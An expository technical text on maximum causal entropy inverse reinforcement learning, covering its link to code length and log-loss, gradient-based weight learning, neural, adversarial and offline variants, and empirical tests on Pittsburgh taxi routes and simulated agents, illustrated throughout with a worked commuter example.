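Suppose that on the first of three mornings the driver takes the back road, meets a jam and detours. On the second the driver takes the main road, and on the third the back road, which is clear. If the lower part of each interval belongs to the back road or the detour, the divisions are:

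| Choice | Probability | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|
| Back road | 0.776 | 0 to 0.776 |
| Detour | 0.750 | 0 to 0.582 |
| Main road | 0.224 | 0.452 to 0.582 |
| Back road | 0.776 | 0.452 to 0.553 |

The width of the last interval is the product of the four probabilities, 0.1012, so the log-loss of the record is −log₂ 0.1012 = 3.305 bits. The sender transmits enough binary digits to specify a number inside the interval. Here 10000 is enough, because every binary fraction that starts 0.10000 lies between 0.5 and 0.53125. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, state that the message exceeds the log-loss by less than two bits, however long the record is.

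In a record of only four choices, the excess cancels the benefit, because one bit per choice would have taken four bits. Recording 1,000 mornings of choices by a driver who follows the fitted policy takes at most 1,084 bits on average with arithmetic coding and 1,388 with separate code words.

### A receiver who sees the states

To read the message, the receiver needs the sender's probabilities, which depend on the state. If both know the dynamics, the features and the weights, and both see each state as it occurs, the receiver can repeat the sender's divisions. The number 0.5 is below 0.776, so the driver took the back road. The receiver sees that the road was jammed, so the driver had another choice to make. Since 0.5 is also below 0.582, the driver took the detour. If the road had been clear, the receiver would have moved on to the next morning.

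Each action adds −log₂ π(a|s) bits to the record, so the record's length equals its cumulative log-loss to within two bits. Chen and Ziebart also equate description length with log-loss in their work on unknown dynamics.

The receiver must write down each action before looking at the next state. Otherwise the next state would give away the choice of road.

Under this rule, no code has an expected length below the causal entropy. Permuter and colleagues prove this for codes that handle one symbol at a time, and a short argument extends it to codes for whole records. A fixed message determines what the receiver would write down after every possible series of states, so it acts as a deterministic policy. Drawing a message of L bits with probability 2^−L gives a mixture of such policies, which is a causally conditioned distribution q. No message is shorter than −log₂ q(A||S), so the expected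 length is at least the expected log-loss of q, which is at least H(A||S).

The bits needed to describe the environment's randomness are counted separately. If the receiver couldn't see the states, the sender would need one more bit on every back-road morning to report whether there was a jam. Under the fitted policy this averages 0.776 bits a morning, which raises the total from 1.082 to 1.858 bits. In the factorization P(A,S) = P(A||S) × P(S||A), the first factor gives the bits for the actions and the second gives the bits for the traffic reports. A better forecast of the driver shortens the record of the actions but not the traffic reports.

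The 0.776 bits saved by letting the receiver see the road are the directed information from states to actions. Permuter and colleagues also show that if the sender reports the states with a code that ignores which road the driver took, the record grows by the directed information from actions to states. In this example, that is 0.767 bits a morning.

The same quantities determine how fast a gambler's wealth grows. *On Directed Information and Gambling* (Permuter, Kim and Weissman, 2008) gives an example in which two horses race repeatedly and the last winner wins again with probability 0.8. A tip that is right 75% of the time raises the expected base-2 logarithm of the gambler's wealth by 0.123 per race, which adds about 9% to growth. In the commuter example, suppose a bookmaker returns twice the stake on each correct bet about a choice. If a gambler always splits the whole stake according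 to the fitted probabilities, the base-2 logarithm of their wealth grows on average by one bit per choice, minus the log-loss. The driver who takes the back road on 67.9% of mornings and always detours makes an average of 1.339 choices a morning, with a log-loss of 1.082 bits. The gambler therefore gains 1.339 − 1.082 = 0.257 bits a morning, or growth of about 20%.

### The shortest length the averages can guarantee

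The expected length of any such code is at least the expected log-loss of some causally conditioned prediction. The minimax theorem for log-loss therefore also applies to codes, as it did in Topsøe's game for a single outcome. An observer who knows only the feature averages and the dynamics gets the shortest guaranteed expected length by basing the code on the maximum causal entropy policy. That length is the policy's causal entropy, apart from the two bits for the whole record.

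For the commuter, the guarantee is 1.082 bits a morning. The next table compares the codes on the driver who always detours and gives each code's largest expected length over all drivers with the same on-time average.

| Code | Driver who always detours (bits a morning) | Worst case (bits a morning) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy | 1.082 | 1.082 |
| Made for this driver | 0.905 | infinite |
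| Uniform, one bit per choice | 1.339 | 1.5 |

The code made for this driver uses 0.177 fewer bits a morning than the general code. This difference is the relative entropy between the driver's policy and the fitted one. The choice of road accounts for 0.036 bits, and jams account for the other 0.141. In a jam, the general code uses 0.415 bits to encode each detour because, unlike the special code, it reserves a code word for waiting.

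For this driver, uniform coding takes 0.257 more bits per morning than the guaranteed code. Its worst case is a driver who always takes the back road. Maximum entropy goal-directedness is also based on a comparison with uniform guessing.

### The cost of the weights

These lengths assume that the receiver already has the features, the weights and the dynamics. Because they exclude the bits needed to send the features and weights, an observer who can choose among many features could keep shortening the encoded record by adding more features, until the weights contained the whole record.

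Two-part codes count this cost. The sender first describes a model and then encodes the data with its help, so the total length is

L(θ) + L(data | θ).

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, recommends the model that minimises the sum of two lengths: the description of the model and the description of the data encoded using that model. The first penalises complicated models, and the second penalises models that predict badly.

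Describing k weights fitted to n observations usually takes (k/2) log₂ n bits, plus a constant, because each weight needs only limited precision. For the commuter's 1,000 mornings, the sender could round θ to the nearest quarter between −4 and 4. Naming one of these 33 values takes about 5 bits, and the rounding lengthens the record by at most about 2.3 bits. With 4,000 mornings, the same rounding error would add four times as many bits to the record, so the sender should halve the spacing, which takes one more bit. Quadrupling n therefore adds one bit per weight, which matches the formula.

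The observer can use this to decide whether to add a second feature. Suppose the driver takes the back road on 80% of mornings and detours around 69.75% of jams. Adding the frequency of the back road as a feature reduces the expected description length by only 0.0065 bits a morning. With the usual code length for a weight, the second feature shortens the total description after about 730 mornings. For the driver who always detours, the same feature saves about 18 bits over the first 100 mornings, and encoding its weight takes 3.3 bits. The usual code length is only a rough guide in that case because the best weights are infinite.

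The bits counted for the model cover only its weights. Describing a feature such as "arrived on time" also takes bits, and the number depends on the language the sender and receiver share. Describing the dynamics takes more bits if the receiver doesn't already know them.

A policy's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes its action probabilities, which differs from the number of bits needed to record its choices. A driver who makes every choice by flipping a coin has a very simple policy, but recording the choices takes one bit for each. If a driver instead follows a fixed timetable of 1,000 randomly chosen roads, the program needs about 1,000 bits to store the timetable. A receiver who has the program then needs no further bits to know which roads the driver takes.

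A driver could also take the back road whenever the next binary digit of π is 1. A short program would then predict every choice of road, but the maximum causal entropy code would still use bits on each one, because the on-time average doesn't capture the pattern. Searching for the shortest program isn't a practical alternative, because no algorithm can compute its length, the Kolmogorov complexity, in general.

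### One record instead of an average

In the game so far, nature chooses probabilities and the sender wants a short expected code length. In practice, the observer usually has a single record and computes the averages from it. Grünwald studies this single-record case for repeated outcomes, such as rolls of a die. Nature then chooses the sequence itself, from those whose average exactly equals the given value.

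For the die, every sequence of rolls that averages 4.5 takes 2.328 bits a roll under the maximum entropy code, because the log-loss is linear in the number of spots. For 10,000 rolls this comes to about 23,280 bits. If both sides know the number of rolls in advance, they can instead number only the sequences with that average and transmit the number of the one that occurred. This saves (k/2) log₂ n bits plus a constant, where k is now the number of averages, or about 8.6 bits for these 10,000 rolls. The formula resembles the one for the number of bits needed to send fitted weights, but here it measures the bits saved by knowing the record's averages exactly.

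The numbering scheme fails when the sender doesn't know how long the sequence will be. A scheme built for 10,000 rolls covers only sequences with the right average at that point, so it can't encode the first half of a 20,000-roll sequence that has the right average at the end but not halfway through. Grünwald proves that when the sequence length is unknown, the maximum entropy code has the smallest worst-case code length per roll.

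When codes are compared by total length, no code is shorter than the maximum entropy code on every permitted sequence if there are only one or two averages. With three or more, such a code exists, and its advantage grows at least in proportion to log n. With k averages, this code in effect encodes the length of the sequence, which takes roughly log₂ n bits, and then numbers the sequences of that length, which saves (k/2) log₂ n bits. The saving outgrows the extra bits once k is at least 3. Grünwald accepts that this challenges the game-theoretic argument for maximum entropy "to some extent". The challenge is mild because the known advantage is logarithmic in n, while the record grows in proportion to n.

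These theorems don't cover an agent whose choices alternate with chance events. For the commuter, even records with identical on-time averages can differ in length, because each jam adds 0.208 bits and each clear road subtracts 0.208. A record of 1,000 mornings, 679 of them punctual, has a length of

1,082 + 0.208 × (jams − clear roads).

Random variation in traffic typically makes an individual record 5 or 6 bits longer or shorter than the guaranteed length. That is close, but only averaging over the environment's randomness removes the difference completely.

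### Encoding the world instead of the actions

In johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, the thing to be encoded is the state of the world. Take an agent with utility function u and a world with finitely many states x. Define a distribution

p₂(x) = exp(αu(x)) / Z,

where α is any positive number and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since −log p₂(x) = log Z − αu(x), a state with higher utility has a shorter code word. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore minimises the expected number of bits needed to describe the state with this code.

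The formula looks like the maximum entropy distribution, but in the post the agent changes the world to suit a fixed code, whereas in maximum causal entropy the observer chooses a code to suit fixed behaviour. The description lengths of the world and of the actions can also move in opposite directions. Suppose being on time has utility log 3, being late has utility 0 and α = 1. Then "on time" takes 0.415 bits to describe and "late" takes 2. A driver who always takes the main road is late every day, so the world has the maximum description length of 2 bits, but a receiver who knows the habit needs no bits for the actions.

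If P is the true distribution of states, the expected length splits into two parts:

E_P[−log p₂(X)] = H(P) + D(P‖p₂).

The agent can shorten the description by making the world more predictable or by bringing its distribution closer to p₂. In a comment on johnswentworth's post, Matt MacDermott says this expected length is one term of the "expected free energy" that the neuroscientist Karl Friston uses to model behaviour.

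Another commenter, localdeity, objects that the number of bits saved can have little to do with how much the agent gains. Suppose the world has 2^100 states and the agent is equally happy with a random three-quarters of them. Reaching the preferred set shortens the description only from 100 bits to 99.58, however much the agent hates the other states. The reply is that such a goal is easy to satisfy, so the reduction should be small. This is reasonable if bits are meant to measure how small a target the agent hits, but then they don't measure what the goal is worth or how much effort it takes. Localdeity points out that lifting ten heavy rocks to the top row of some shelves takes more work than placing them in the bottom row, though both arrangements are equally specific.

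### Measuring AI systems in bits

Qin and Zhang's June 2026 paper uses code length to measure how much each part of an agentic system contributes. Such a system combines a language model with tools, retrieved documents and feedback. The sender and receiver share the whole system, and the score is the number of further bits the receiver needs to reconstruct a target. A component's value is the average number of bits it saves.

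In one test, a small language model encoded 6,005 moves from 100 online chess games. It used 9.828 bits a move when it treated each game as ordinary text, and 6.545 when a chess program gave both sender and receiver the legal moves in each position. Like the commuter's road, the list is already available to the receiver, so it doesn't need to be encoded. The list saved 3.283 bits a move, but the model still predicted moves worse than uniform guessing among the legal ones, which would take only about 5 bits because a chess position typically offers about 30 legal moves.

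In another test, answers to 100 questions took an average of 24.46 bits to encode without documents and 6.17 bits with relevant ones. Irrelevant documents saved 2.95 bits on average but made the code longer for 24 of the questions. Qin and Zhang argue that such figures are more informative than success rates, because success probabilities of 2^−100 and 2^−10 both look like zero but differ by 90 bits.

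Their protein-design test supports this less well. Feedback from a checking program raised the success rate from 68% to 98% and cut the average message length from 403 to 28 bits. A success takes about six bits, while a failure requires sending the whole protein, so the averages mostly reflect the failure rates. Qin and Zhang describe all the experiments as small and exploratory.

The measure also differs from the description length of behaviour because it encodes chess moves made by human players. The score therefore shows how well the system predicts those moves, not how predictable the system's own actions are.

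## Learning the reward weights from demonstrations

The guarantees and code lengths above took the commuter's weight, log 3, as given. In the standard method for finding the weights, an observer starts with a guess, works out how an agent with those weights would behave, and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the predicted and observed feature averages.

### The gradient

The best weights minimise the dual function g(θ) = V(start) − θ·μ_E. To find its gradient, differentiate the soft recursion with respect to θ. The derivative of a softened maximum is an average over actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities:

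∇V_t(s) = Σ_a π_t(a|s) ∇Q_t(s,a), where ∇Q_t(s,a) = f(s,a) + E[∇V_t+1(s') | s,a].

These equations add up the features that an agent following π collects on average from state s onwards. At the starting state the total is the policy's feature expectation, μ(π_θ), so

∇g(θ) = μ(π_θ) − μ_E.

To reduce g, the observer moves θ against the gradient, in proportion to the observed feature averages minus the predicted ones. If the driver is on time more often than predicted, the weight on punctuality goes up. The gradient is zero exactly when the observed and predicted averages match.

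Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give the curvature of g. For a single feature, it is a sum over decisions, and each decision contributes the variance of the expected future feature total across the policy's actions. Variances are never negative, so g is convex. At θ = log 3, the commuter's choice at home contributes 0.133 and the choice in a jam contributes 0.073, so the curvature is 0.206. Raising θ by 0.1 therefore raises the predicted on-time average by about 0.02.

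### Why this is also maximum likelihood

A statistician might instead choose the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. The dynamics don't depend on θ, so only the causally conditioned probability of the actions matters. The telescoping sum behind the log-loss guarantee gives its average logarithm:

E[log π_θ(A||S)] = θ·μ_E − V(start) = −g(θ).

Maximising the likelihood and minimising g are therefore the same problem, as Gleave and Toyer show by comparing the two gradients.

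The equality holds for averages over the true dynamics, but a finite record rarely contains chance events in exactly their expected proportions. Suppose that in 100 mornings the driver takes the back road 78 times, meets 45 jams instead of the expected 39, detours around 34 of them, and is on time on 67 mornings. Matching the on-time average gives a weight of 1.055, but maximising the likelihood of the driver's choices gives 1.126. The likelihood depends only on the probability of each choice given the road conditions the driver met, so bad luck with jams doesn't in itself lower the estimated weight. In large samples, matching the raw average takes about 6% more mornings than maximum likelihood to reach the same accuracy.

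Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the negative log-likelihood of finite data need not be convex if the dynamics are random. In their example, which uses a single trajectory with two decisions, this loss is 1.292 nats at one pair of weights and 1.480 at another, but 1.643 halfway between them. With deterministic dynamics, the two objectives agree on any record and both are convex. For random dynamics, they leave open whether any method can be both as accurate as maximum likelihood and reliably computable.

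In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues proposed a remedy for unachievable averages that works well in the commuter example. The observer estimates the driver's choice probabilities as 78/100 and 34/45, then uses the known jam rate of one half to compute the average they imply. That average is 0.685, which gives a weight of 1.126, and the problem stays convex. The calculation requires a decent estimate of the agent's choices in every state that matters, which is unrealistic when there are thousands of states.

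### The algorithm

Each iteration has three steps:

1. The backward pass runs the soft recursion from the last decision to the first and gives the policy π_θ.
2. The forward pass computes D_t(s), the probability of being in state s at time t. It begins with the distribution over starting states and applies D_t+1(s') = Σ D_t(s) π_t(a|s) P(s'|s,a), summing over s and a. Adding up D_t(s) π_t(a|s) f(s,a) over all times, states and actions gives the predicted averages.
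3. The observer adds α(μ_E − μ(π_θ)) to θ, where α is the step size.

The forward pass printed in the 2010 paper has an action probability where the transition probability P(s'|s,a) should be.

For the commuter at θ = 0, the backward pass gives probabilities of 0.586 for the back road and 0.5 for the detour. In the forward pass, the driver reaches a clear road with probability 0.293 and a jam with the same probability, and takes a detour with probability 0.146. The predicted on-time average is 0.293 + 0.146 = 0.439. The observed average is 0.679, so the difference is 0.240. With a step size of 4, the iterations are:

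| Steps taken | θ | Predicted on-time average | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.439 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 0.959 | 0.650 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 1.076 | 0.674 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 1.095 | 0.678 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 1.098 | 0.679 | 0.000 |

After four steps, θ is within 0.001 of log 3. A step size of 1 would take about 30 steps to get this close, and a step size of 10 would keep jumping back and forth across log 3. Because g is convex, gradient descent with suitable step sizes reaches the best weights from any starting point, if finite best weights exist.

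With |S| states, |A| actions and T time steps, each pass takes about T|A||S|² operations. Rawat and Rust give |A||S|² for a single step of ordinary value iteration, which has the same structure. A pass takes far fewer operations when each action has few possible results. The Pittsburgh road network that Ziebart and colleagues used in 2008 had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible moves between them. One step of the recursion on this network involves 900,000 transitions, but it would involve 270 billion if every move could end on any segment.

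Continuous states are much harder to handle because a grid with N points in each of d dimensions has N^d states. For a robot described by 14 joint positions and speeds, even ten points per dimension gives 10^14 states.

### Sampling error and the penalty on weights

After 100 mornings, the commuter's on-time average has a standard error of 0.047. Dividing this by the curvature gives a standard error of about 0.23 for θ, which is a fifth of θ's value.

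In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues pointed out that the largest likely error in the averages grows only slowly with the number of features. If the total of each of k features lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ all the averages from n demonstrations are within

√(log(2k/δ) / 2n)

of their true values. For 100 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this is 0.136 for one feature and 0.230 for a thousand.

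The observer can allow for such errors with a tolerance β on each average, as before. Every feature then has two constraints, a lower limit of μ_E − β and an upper limit of μ_E + β, with non-negative multipliers θ⁺ and θ⁻. Their difference is the weight θ, and the tolerances add β(θ⁺ + θ⁻) to the dual function. At the minimum, at least one of the two multipliers is zero, so the sum equals |θ|. The observer therefore minimises

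g(θ) + Σ β_j |θ_j|,

where j runs over the features. This is why a tolerance on the averages acts as a penalty on the size of the weights.

For the commuter, the earlier tolerance of 0.1 reduces the net gradient at θ = 0 from 0.240 to 0.140, and the weight stops rising at 0.636, as before. A tolerance of 0.25 exceeds the unpenalized gradient of 0.240, so the weight stays at zero. The penalty therefore discards any feature whose observed average is within its tolerance of the average predicted from the other features.

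*Maximum entropy distribution estimation with generalized regularization* (Dudík and Schapire, 2006) extends this correspondence to a wide class of convex penalties. A squared penalty, ½λ‖θ‖², corresponds to subtracting the squared mismatch, divided by 2λ, from the entropy, rather than setting a fixed tolerance. At the solution, the remaining mismatch is λθ, so features with larger weights have larger mismatches. With λ = 0.01, the perfectly punctual driver's weight, which would otherwise be infinite, is about 3.7.

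Their theorems concern single outcomes, but Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2010 that the duality argument also applies to the causal case. Choosing λ or β still requires a judgement about how far to trust the data, and the choice affects how strong the agent's preferences appear.

### Neural-network rewards

A neural network can replace the weighted sum of features with a more flexible reward r_θ(s,a), where θ now stands for all the network's parameters. Differentiating the recursion as before gives the direction in which the likelihood rises:

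E_demo[Σ ∇r_θ(S_t,A_t)] − E_π[Σ ∇r_θ(S_t,A_t)].

The first average is over the demonstrations and the second is over the current policy's trajectories. When the reward is linear, ∇r_θ is f, and the expression reduces to the earlier formula. Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues used the approach in 2015 to learn rewards for grid worlds.

The function g is still convex in the rewards, but the rewards are no longer linear in the parameters, so g need not be convex in θ. Suppose the commuter's reward for punctuality is the product of two parameters, *u* and *v*. The pairs (1, 1.099) and (−1, −1.099) both give the best-fitting reward, log 3, but at their midpoint, (0, 0), the predicted on-time average is only 0.439. The gradient is also zero there, because changing either parameter alone has no effect while the other is zero, so a gradient search that starts at (0, 0) never moves.

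Gleave and Toyer write that the feature-matching justification does not hold for non-linear rewards, but that such rewards still seem to work well in practice. Part of the justification still applies if the reward network's last layer is linear. When the gradient reaches zero, the demonstrator and the policy have the same average outputs from the layer before the last, and the policy is the maximum causal entropy policy for those outputs. However, these features are learned from the same demonstrations used to estimate their averages, so the error bound for features chosen in advance no longer applies, and the log-loss guarantee depends on how accurate the averages are.

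### Replacing the two passes with samples

For large problems, the forward pass is easier to replace than the backward pass, because the observer can run the policy many times in a simulator and average the features. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this with records of payment fraud. The method takes the first few payments of a real sequence, lets the current policy continue it, and compares the features of the simulated and real continuations. The reward is linear, and its features include combinations such as switching cards on the same device after the system rejects a payment. A squared penalty and a hard limit keep the weights small.

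This gives up the exact gradient, but the sampling error shrinks with more simulations. The error from approximating the backward pass is harder to control. Between reward updates, He and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a neural-network policy that chooses from a short list of candidate payments. If the policy isn't fully trained on the current reward, the difference in features partly reflects incomplete training, and the update can push the weights in the wrong direction.

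Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2016, corrects for an imperfectly trained policy by importance sampling. The observer draws trajectories τ from any convenient distribution q and gives each one the weight

w(τ) = exp(r_θ(τ)) / q(τ),

where r_θ(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. Dividing the weighted sum of the gradients by the sum of the weights estimates the second average. A few steps of reinforcement learning after each reward update keep q close to the current policy. If q gives a trajectory a thousandth of its proper probability, that trajectory will hardly ever appear in the sample, and when it does it will swamp the others. The original method therefore mixed an approximation of the demonstrator's trajectories into q, and it used penalties suited to tasks with a definite goal.

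The importance weights rely on the 2008 formula, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to its exponentiated reward, so the method is exact only for deterministic dynamics. Suppose q accepts the earlier gamble, with its reward of +4 or −4, half the time. If q(τ) counts only the action probabilities, because the observer doesn't know the dynamics, a safe choice has weight 2, a win has weight 109 and a loss has weight 0.04. After weighting, gambles make up 96% of the sample instead of half. This is the same bias as in the 2008 approximation, and more samples won't remove it.

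### Learning with a discriminator

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids importance weights by training a classifier, called a discriminator, to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the policy's. According to Gleave and Toyer's account, the discriminator gives the probability that an action came from the demonstrator as

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)),

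where f is now a learned function instead of a list of features. The policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. On average this is f plus an entropy bonus, the same objective as before. The two networks take turns, each adapting to the other.

Suppose the driver detours around 75% of jams, the current policy detours around 50%, and both meet jams equally often. The best discriminator assigns a probability of 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6 that a detour came from the driver. This corresponds to exp f = 0.75, which is the driver's probability of detouring. If training converges, the policy matches the driver's policy π_E, D is ½ everywhere, and f equals log π_E.

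This limit is Q − V for the demonstrator's reward, not the reward itself. At home, f is 1.242 higher for the back road because f includes what is likely to happen later, even though the choice itself earns the commuter nothing. Fu and colleagues use a special form of f to separate the reward from these later effects. Gleave and Toyer note that the main theorems assume deterministic dynamics, and that the results on recovering f also need a condition on how states connect.

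The method also loses convexity, and its alternating training is not guaranteed to converge. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, left the method out of their comparison because it performed poorly even after extensive tuning.

Many implementations in effect give zero reward after an episode ends, which can also cause problems. In Hopper, a simulation of a one-legged robot, the episode ends when the robot falls over, so a constant positive reward for every step is enough to produce seemingly competent hopping. A good score in such a task is therefore weak evidence that the method has learned anything from the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing methods on fixed-length episodes.

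### Convergence without solving each problem exactly

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) distinguishes nested-loop methods, which solve a full reinforcement learning problem for every reward update, from single-loop methods, which use less computation and improve the policy only slightly each time. It proposes a method with no loop.

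The exact algorithm has a nested loop, and its convergence proof assumes that each backward pass is exact. Zhang and colleagues study inexact backward passes, using neural networks with one hidden layer to represent both the reward and Q. In their first method, the number of Q updates between reward updates grows by one each round. Their second method always makes one Q update per reward update, but changes the reward more slowly than Q so that the policy can keep up with the reward.

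After K rounds, the average squared gradient falls roughly as K^(−1/4) for the first method and K^(−1/8) for the second, single-loop method, apart from an error that shrinks as the networks get wider. The two guarantees are equivalent for the same number of Q updates, because K rounds of the first method need about K²/2 of them. Both are very slow. For the single-loop method, halving the permitted average squared gradient multiplies the guaranteed number of steps by 256.

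A zero gradient doesn't guarantee the best reward, since the problem isn't convex. Zhang and colleagues prove that it does in the limit of infinitely wide networks, where the reward is almost a linear function of its parameters. Their bound on the number of demonstrations is less convincing. It falls with the square of the network's width, so for a wide enough network it is less than one, but a single demonstration isn't enough to learn how punctual a driver is.

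They also tested the single-loop method on four simulated robots, using one demonstration for each and averaging results over three runs. It earned between 83% and almost 100% of the demonstrator's reward. A method that copies actions directly earned at most 13%, and generative adversarial imitation learning, which also uses a discriminator, earned between 19% and 77%. The networks had only 64 units in each layer, and the policy trained for ten episodes between reward updates, so the theorems don't cover these experiments. The scores measure only reward, and a policy can earn a high reward while predicting individual actions badly.

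### Learning from a fixed record

All these methods run the policy in the environment or a simulator. An observer who has only old records, such as hospital treatment histories, can't do that. Offline methods use the records alone.

One approach is to estimate the dynamics from the records and then proceed as usual. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a version that Zeng and colleagues published in 2023. This version fits a transition model by maximum likelihood, solves the soft problem in that model, and updates the reward to raise the likelihood of the recorded actions. The policy might otherwise exploit the model's errors where data are scarce, so the method adds a conservatism penalty, which lowers the value of actions the records don't support.

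Errors in the estimated dynamics carry over to the weights. If the commuter's observer has seen the back road on only ten mornings and it was jammed on eight of them, the estimated jam rate is 80% instead of 50%. Matching the on-time average of 0.679 then requires a weight of 1.31 instead of 1.10, because being on time that often on such a bad road would require a stronger preference for punctuality. These errors also invalidate the log-loss guarantee. The conservatism penalty moves the policy further from the maximum causal entropy solution by favouring recorded actions for a reason unrelated to the agent's reward.

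Zeng and colleagues bound the squared error of the reward by a term that shrinks as 1/√N for N observations, plus a term for errors in the model. According to the lecture note, this result assumes a simple linear structure and doesn't extend directly to neural networks. The note's author regards the method as a neural version of an older technique from econometrics, and the conservatism penalty as a separate idea that could be added to almost any estimator. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) combines maximum likelihood with a similar penalty, but never generates trajectories from its policy.

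Other offline methods estimate the agent's action probabilities first and work out the reward afterwards. Since log π = Q − V, the reward in the discounted case must satisfy

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s') | s,a].

The policy alone doesn't determine V, so the observer needs a further rule to choose one reward among many. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) fits the policy by penalised maximum likelihood, chooses the reward by least squares, and gives error bounds for finite samples. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) similarly reduces the problem to standard supervised learning.

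These two-stage methods avoid the repeated planning, but they no longer choose the most random policy that matches a few averages. Their predictions come from the first stage, behavioural cloning, which fits action probabilities directly to the recorded states and actions. If the commuter's records contain no jams, the first stage has no evidence about detours, whereas the exact method would still predict them from the weight on punctuality.

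Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that behavioural cloning is a special case of the maximum causal entropy problem, in which the candidate rewards are the logarithms of the candidate policies. Every soft value is then zero, so the dynamics have no effect. Whether behavioural cloning or learning a reward needs fewer demonstrations depends on whether the policy or the reward has the simpler description. A taxi driver's choices vary with every junction and destination, but in the 2008 Pittsburgh study the same 22 road features described all the trips, which favours learning a reward. Fitting the policy directly is better for an agent with simple habits that no reward in the observer's class explains.

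## How well the method predicts, and where its picture of choice fails

The log-loss guarantee holds for any agent with the observed averages, so it gives no reason to expect people to behave like the fitted policy. Tests on taxi drivers, simulated agents and Google Maps users give some idea of how closely the policy matches actual behavior. They also show where the model goes wrong, most clearly when several of an agent's options are nearly the same.

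### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

In the best-known test, published in 2008, Ziebart and colleagues recorded the positions of 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They matched the positions to a map of over 300,000 road segments and split them into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained the model on a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403.

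Each model predicted the route of a test trip from its origin and destination. One competing model chose the fastest route, and another was maximum margin planning. The closest alternative was an action-based model, which sets the probability of each turn in proportion to exp Q\*, where Q\* is the value of taking that turn and driving optimally afterwards. It describes a driver who may make a mistake at the current junction but expects to drive optimally after it.

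| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum entropy model was significantly better on every measure, though it matched only about 1.5 percentage points more of the distance than the action-based model. It matched nearly 80% of the distance, which Rawat and Rust incorrectly describe as predicting nearly 80% of paths. It matched at least 90% of the distance on only 53% of trips.

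The lead in log-probability is more impressive. If the logarithms are natural, a difference of 1.06 means the maximum entropy model typically gave the driver's route about 2.9 times as much probability, a gain of 1.5 bits per trip. The paper is inconsistent about whether this difference comes from training or test trips, but with 22 weights and about 1,850 training trips, the training and test figures should differ by only about 0.01.

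A more serious doubt is that the choice of possible routes may have exaggerated the maximum entropy model's lead. To save time, the group trained the model on a limited class of reasonably good paths. If they also used this class to compute the log-probabilities, the model had fewer routes to divide its probability among.

The study treated the road network as deterministic, so its results support the 2008 model and the causal model equally and can't show what causal entropy adds.

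### Destinations, pedestrians and daily routines

In later work on the same drivers, Ziebart and colleagues added the time of day, accidents, roadworks and congestion to the model. It then matched 82.6% of route distance, compared with 72.5% for the fastest route. They also tested Markov models, which predict the next turn from how often drivers made it before, given the destination or the last few road segments. These matched about 62%. A frequency model has to learn the turns afresh for each destination, whereas learned road preferences also apply to new destinations.

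The same model can infer where a driver is going. Suppose the driver started at A and has reached B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a destination g is proportional to

P(g) × exp(V_g(B) − V_g(A)),

where P(g) is its prior probability and V_g is the soft value when g is the goal. The reward already collected between A and B is the same for every destination, so it cancels. A destination becomes more likely if the driver has made good progress towards it. The method did much better than a Markov model. It was also somewhat better than Predestination, an earlier system based on travel time, when drivers had completed 10–30% or 90% of the trip.

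*Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) used maximum entropy to help robots stay out of people's way. The learned cost function depends on features of the surroundings, so it still applies if someone moves the furniture or the robot is in a different building.

A planner that uses only positions on a floor plan does not account for momentum. *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning* adds the cost of changing direction to the planner's estimate of the remaining cost. This hybrid of planning and direct imitation improved on the 2008 taxi results, which suggests that local habits contain information the original model did not capture. However, the optimisation is no longer convex.

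A preliminary test on the daily activities of 12,248 Americans measured prediction error in bits. Over a day of 288 five-minute steps, uniform guessing among 18 kinds of activity gave an error of 1,200.9 bits, compared with 122.6 for a Markov model and 118.3 for the maximum entropy model. Nearly all of the improvement over guessing comes from the fact that people usually continue what they are doing. The maximum entropy model's small advantage over the Markov model may come more from its information about age, gender and time of day than from its account of choice.

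### Simulated agents in random environments

Ziebart and colleagues (2010) tested the causal method in settings with random outcomes, but only in simulations. The most direct test of causal entropy was a pursuit game on a four-by-four grid. Each of the three agents had its own chance of moving successfully and its own preferences about sharing a square with each of the others. Sometimes an agent helped its pursuer corner a more attractive target so that the pursuer would leave it alone.

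For each of six sets of preferences, the researchers trained the models on five 40-step runs and tested them on a sixth. The causal model consistently had a lower log-loss per action than a non-causal model, which in effect lets agents choose chance outcomes at a penalty. The test is small, but it is not circular, because the simulated agents did not follow the fitted model's formula. At each step they drew a planning horizon at random and acted optimally for it.

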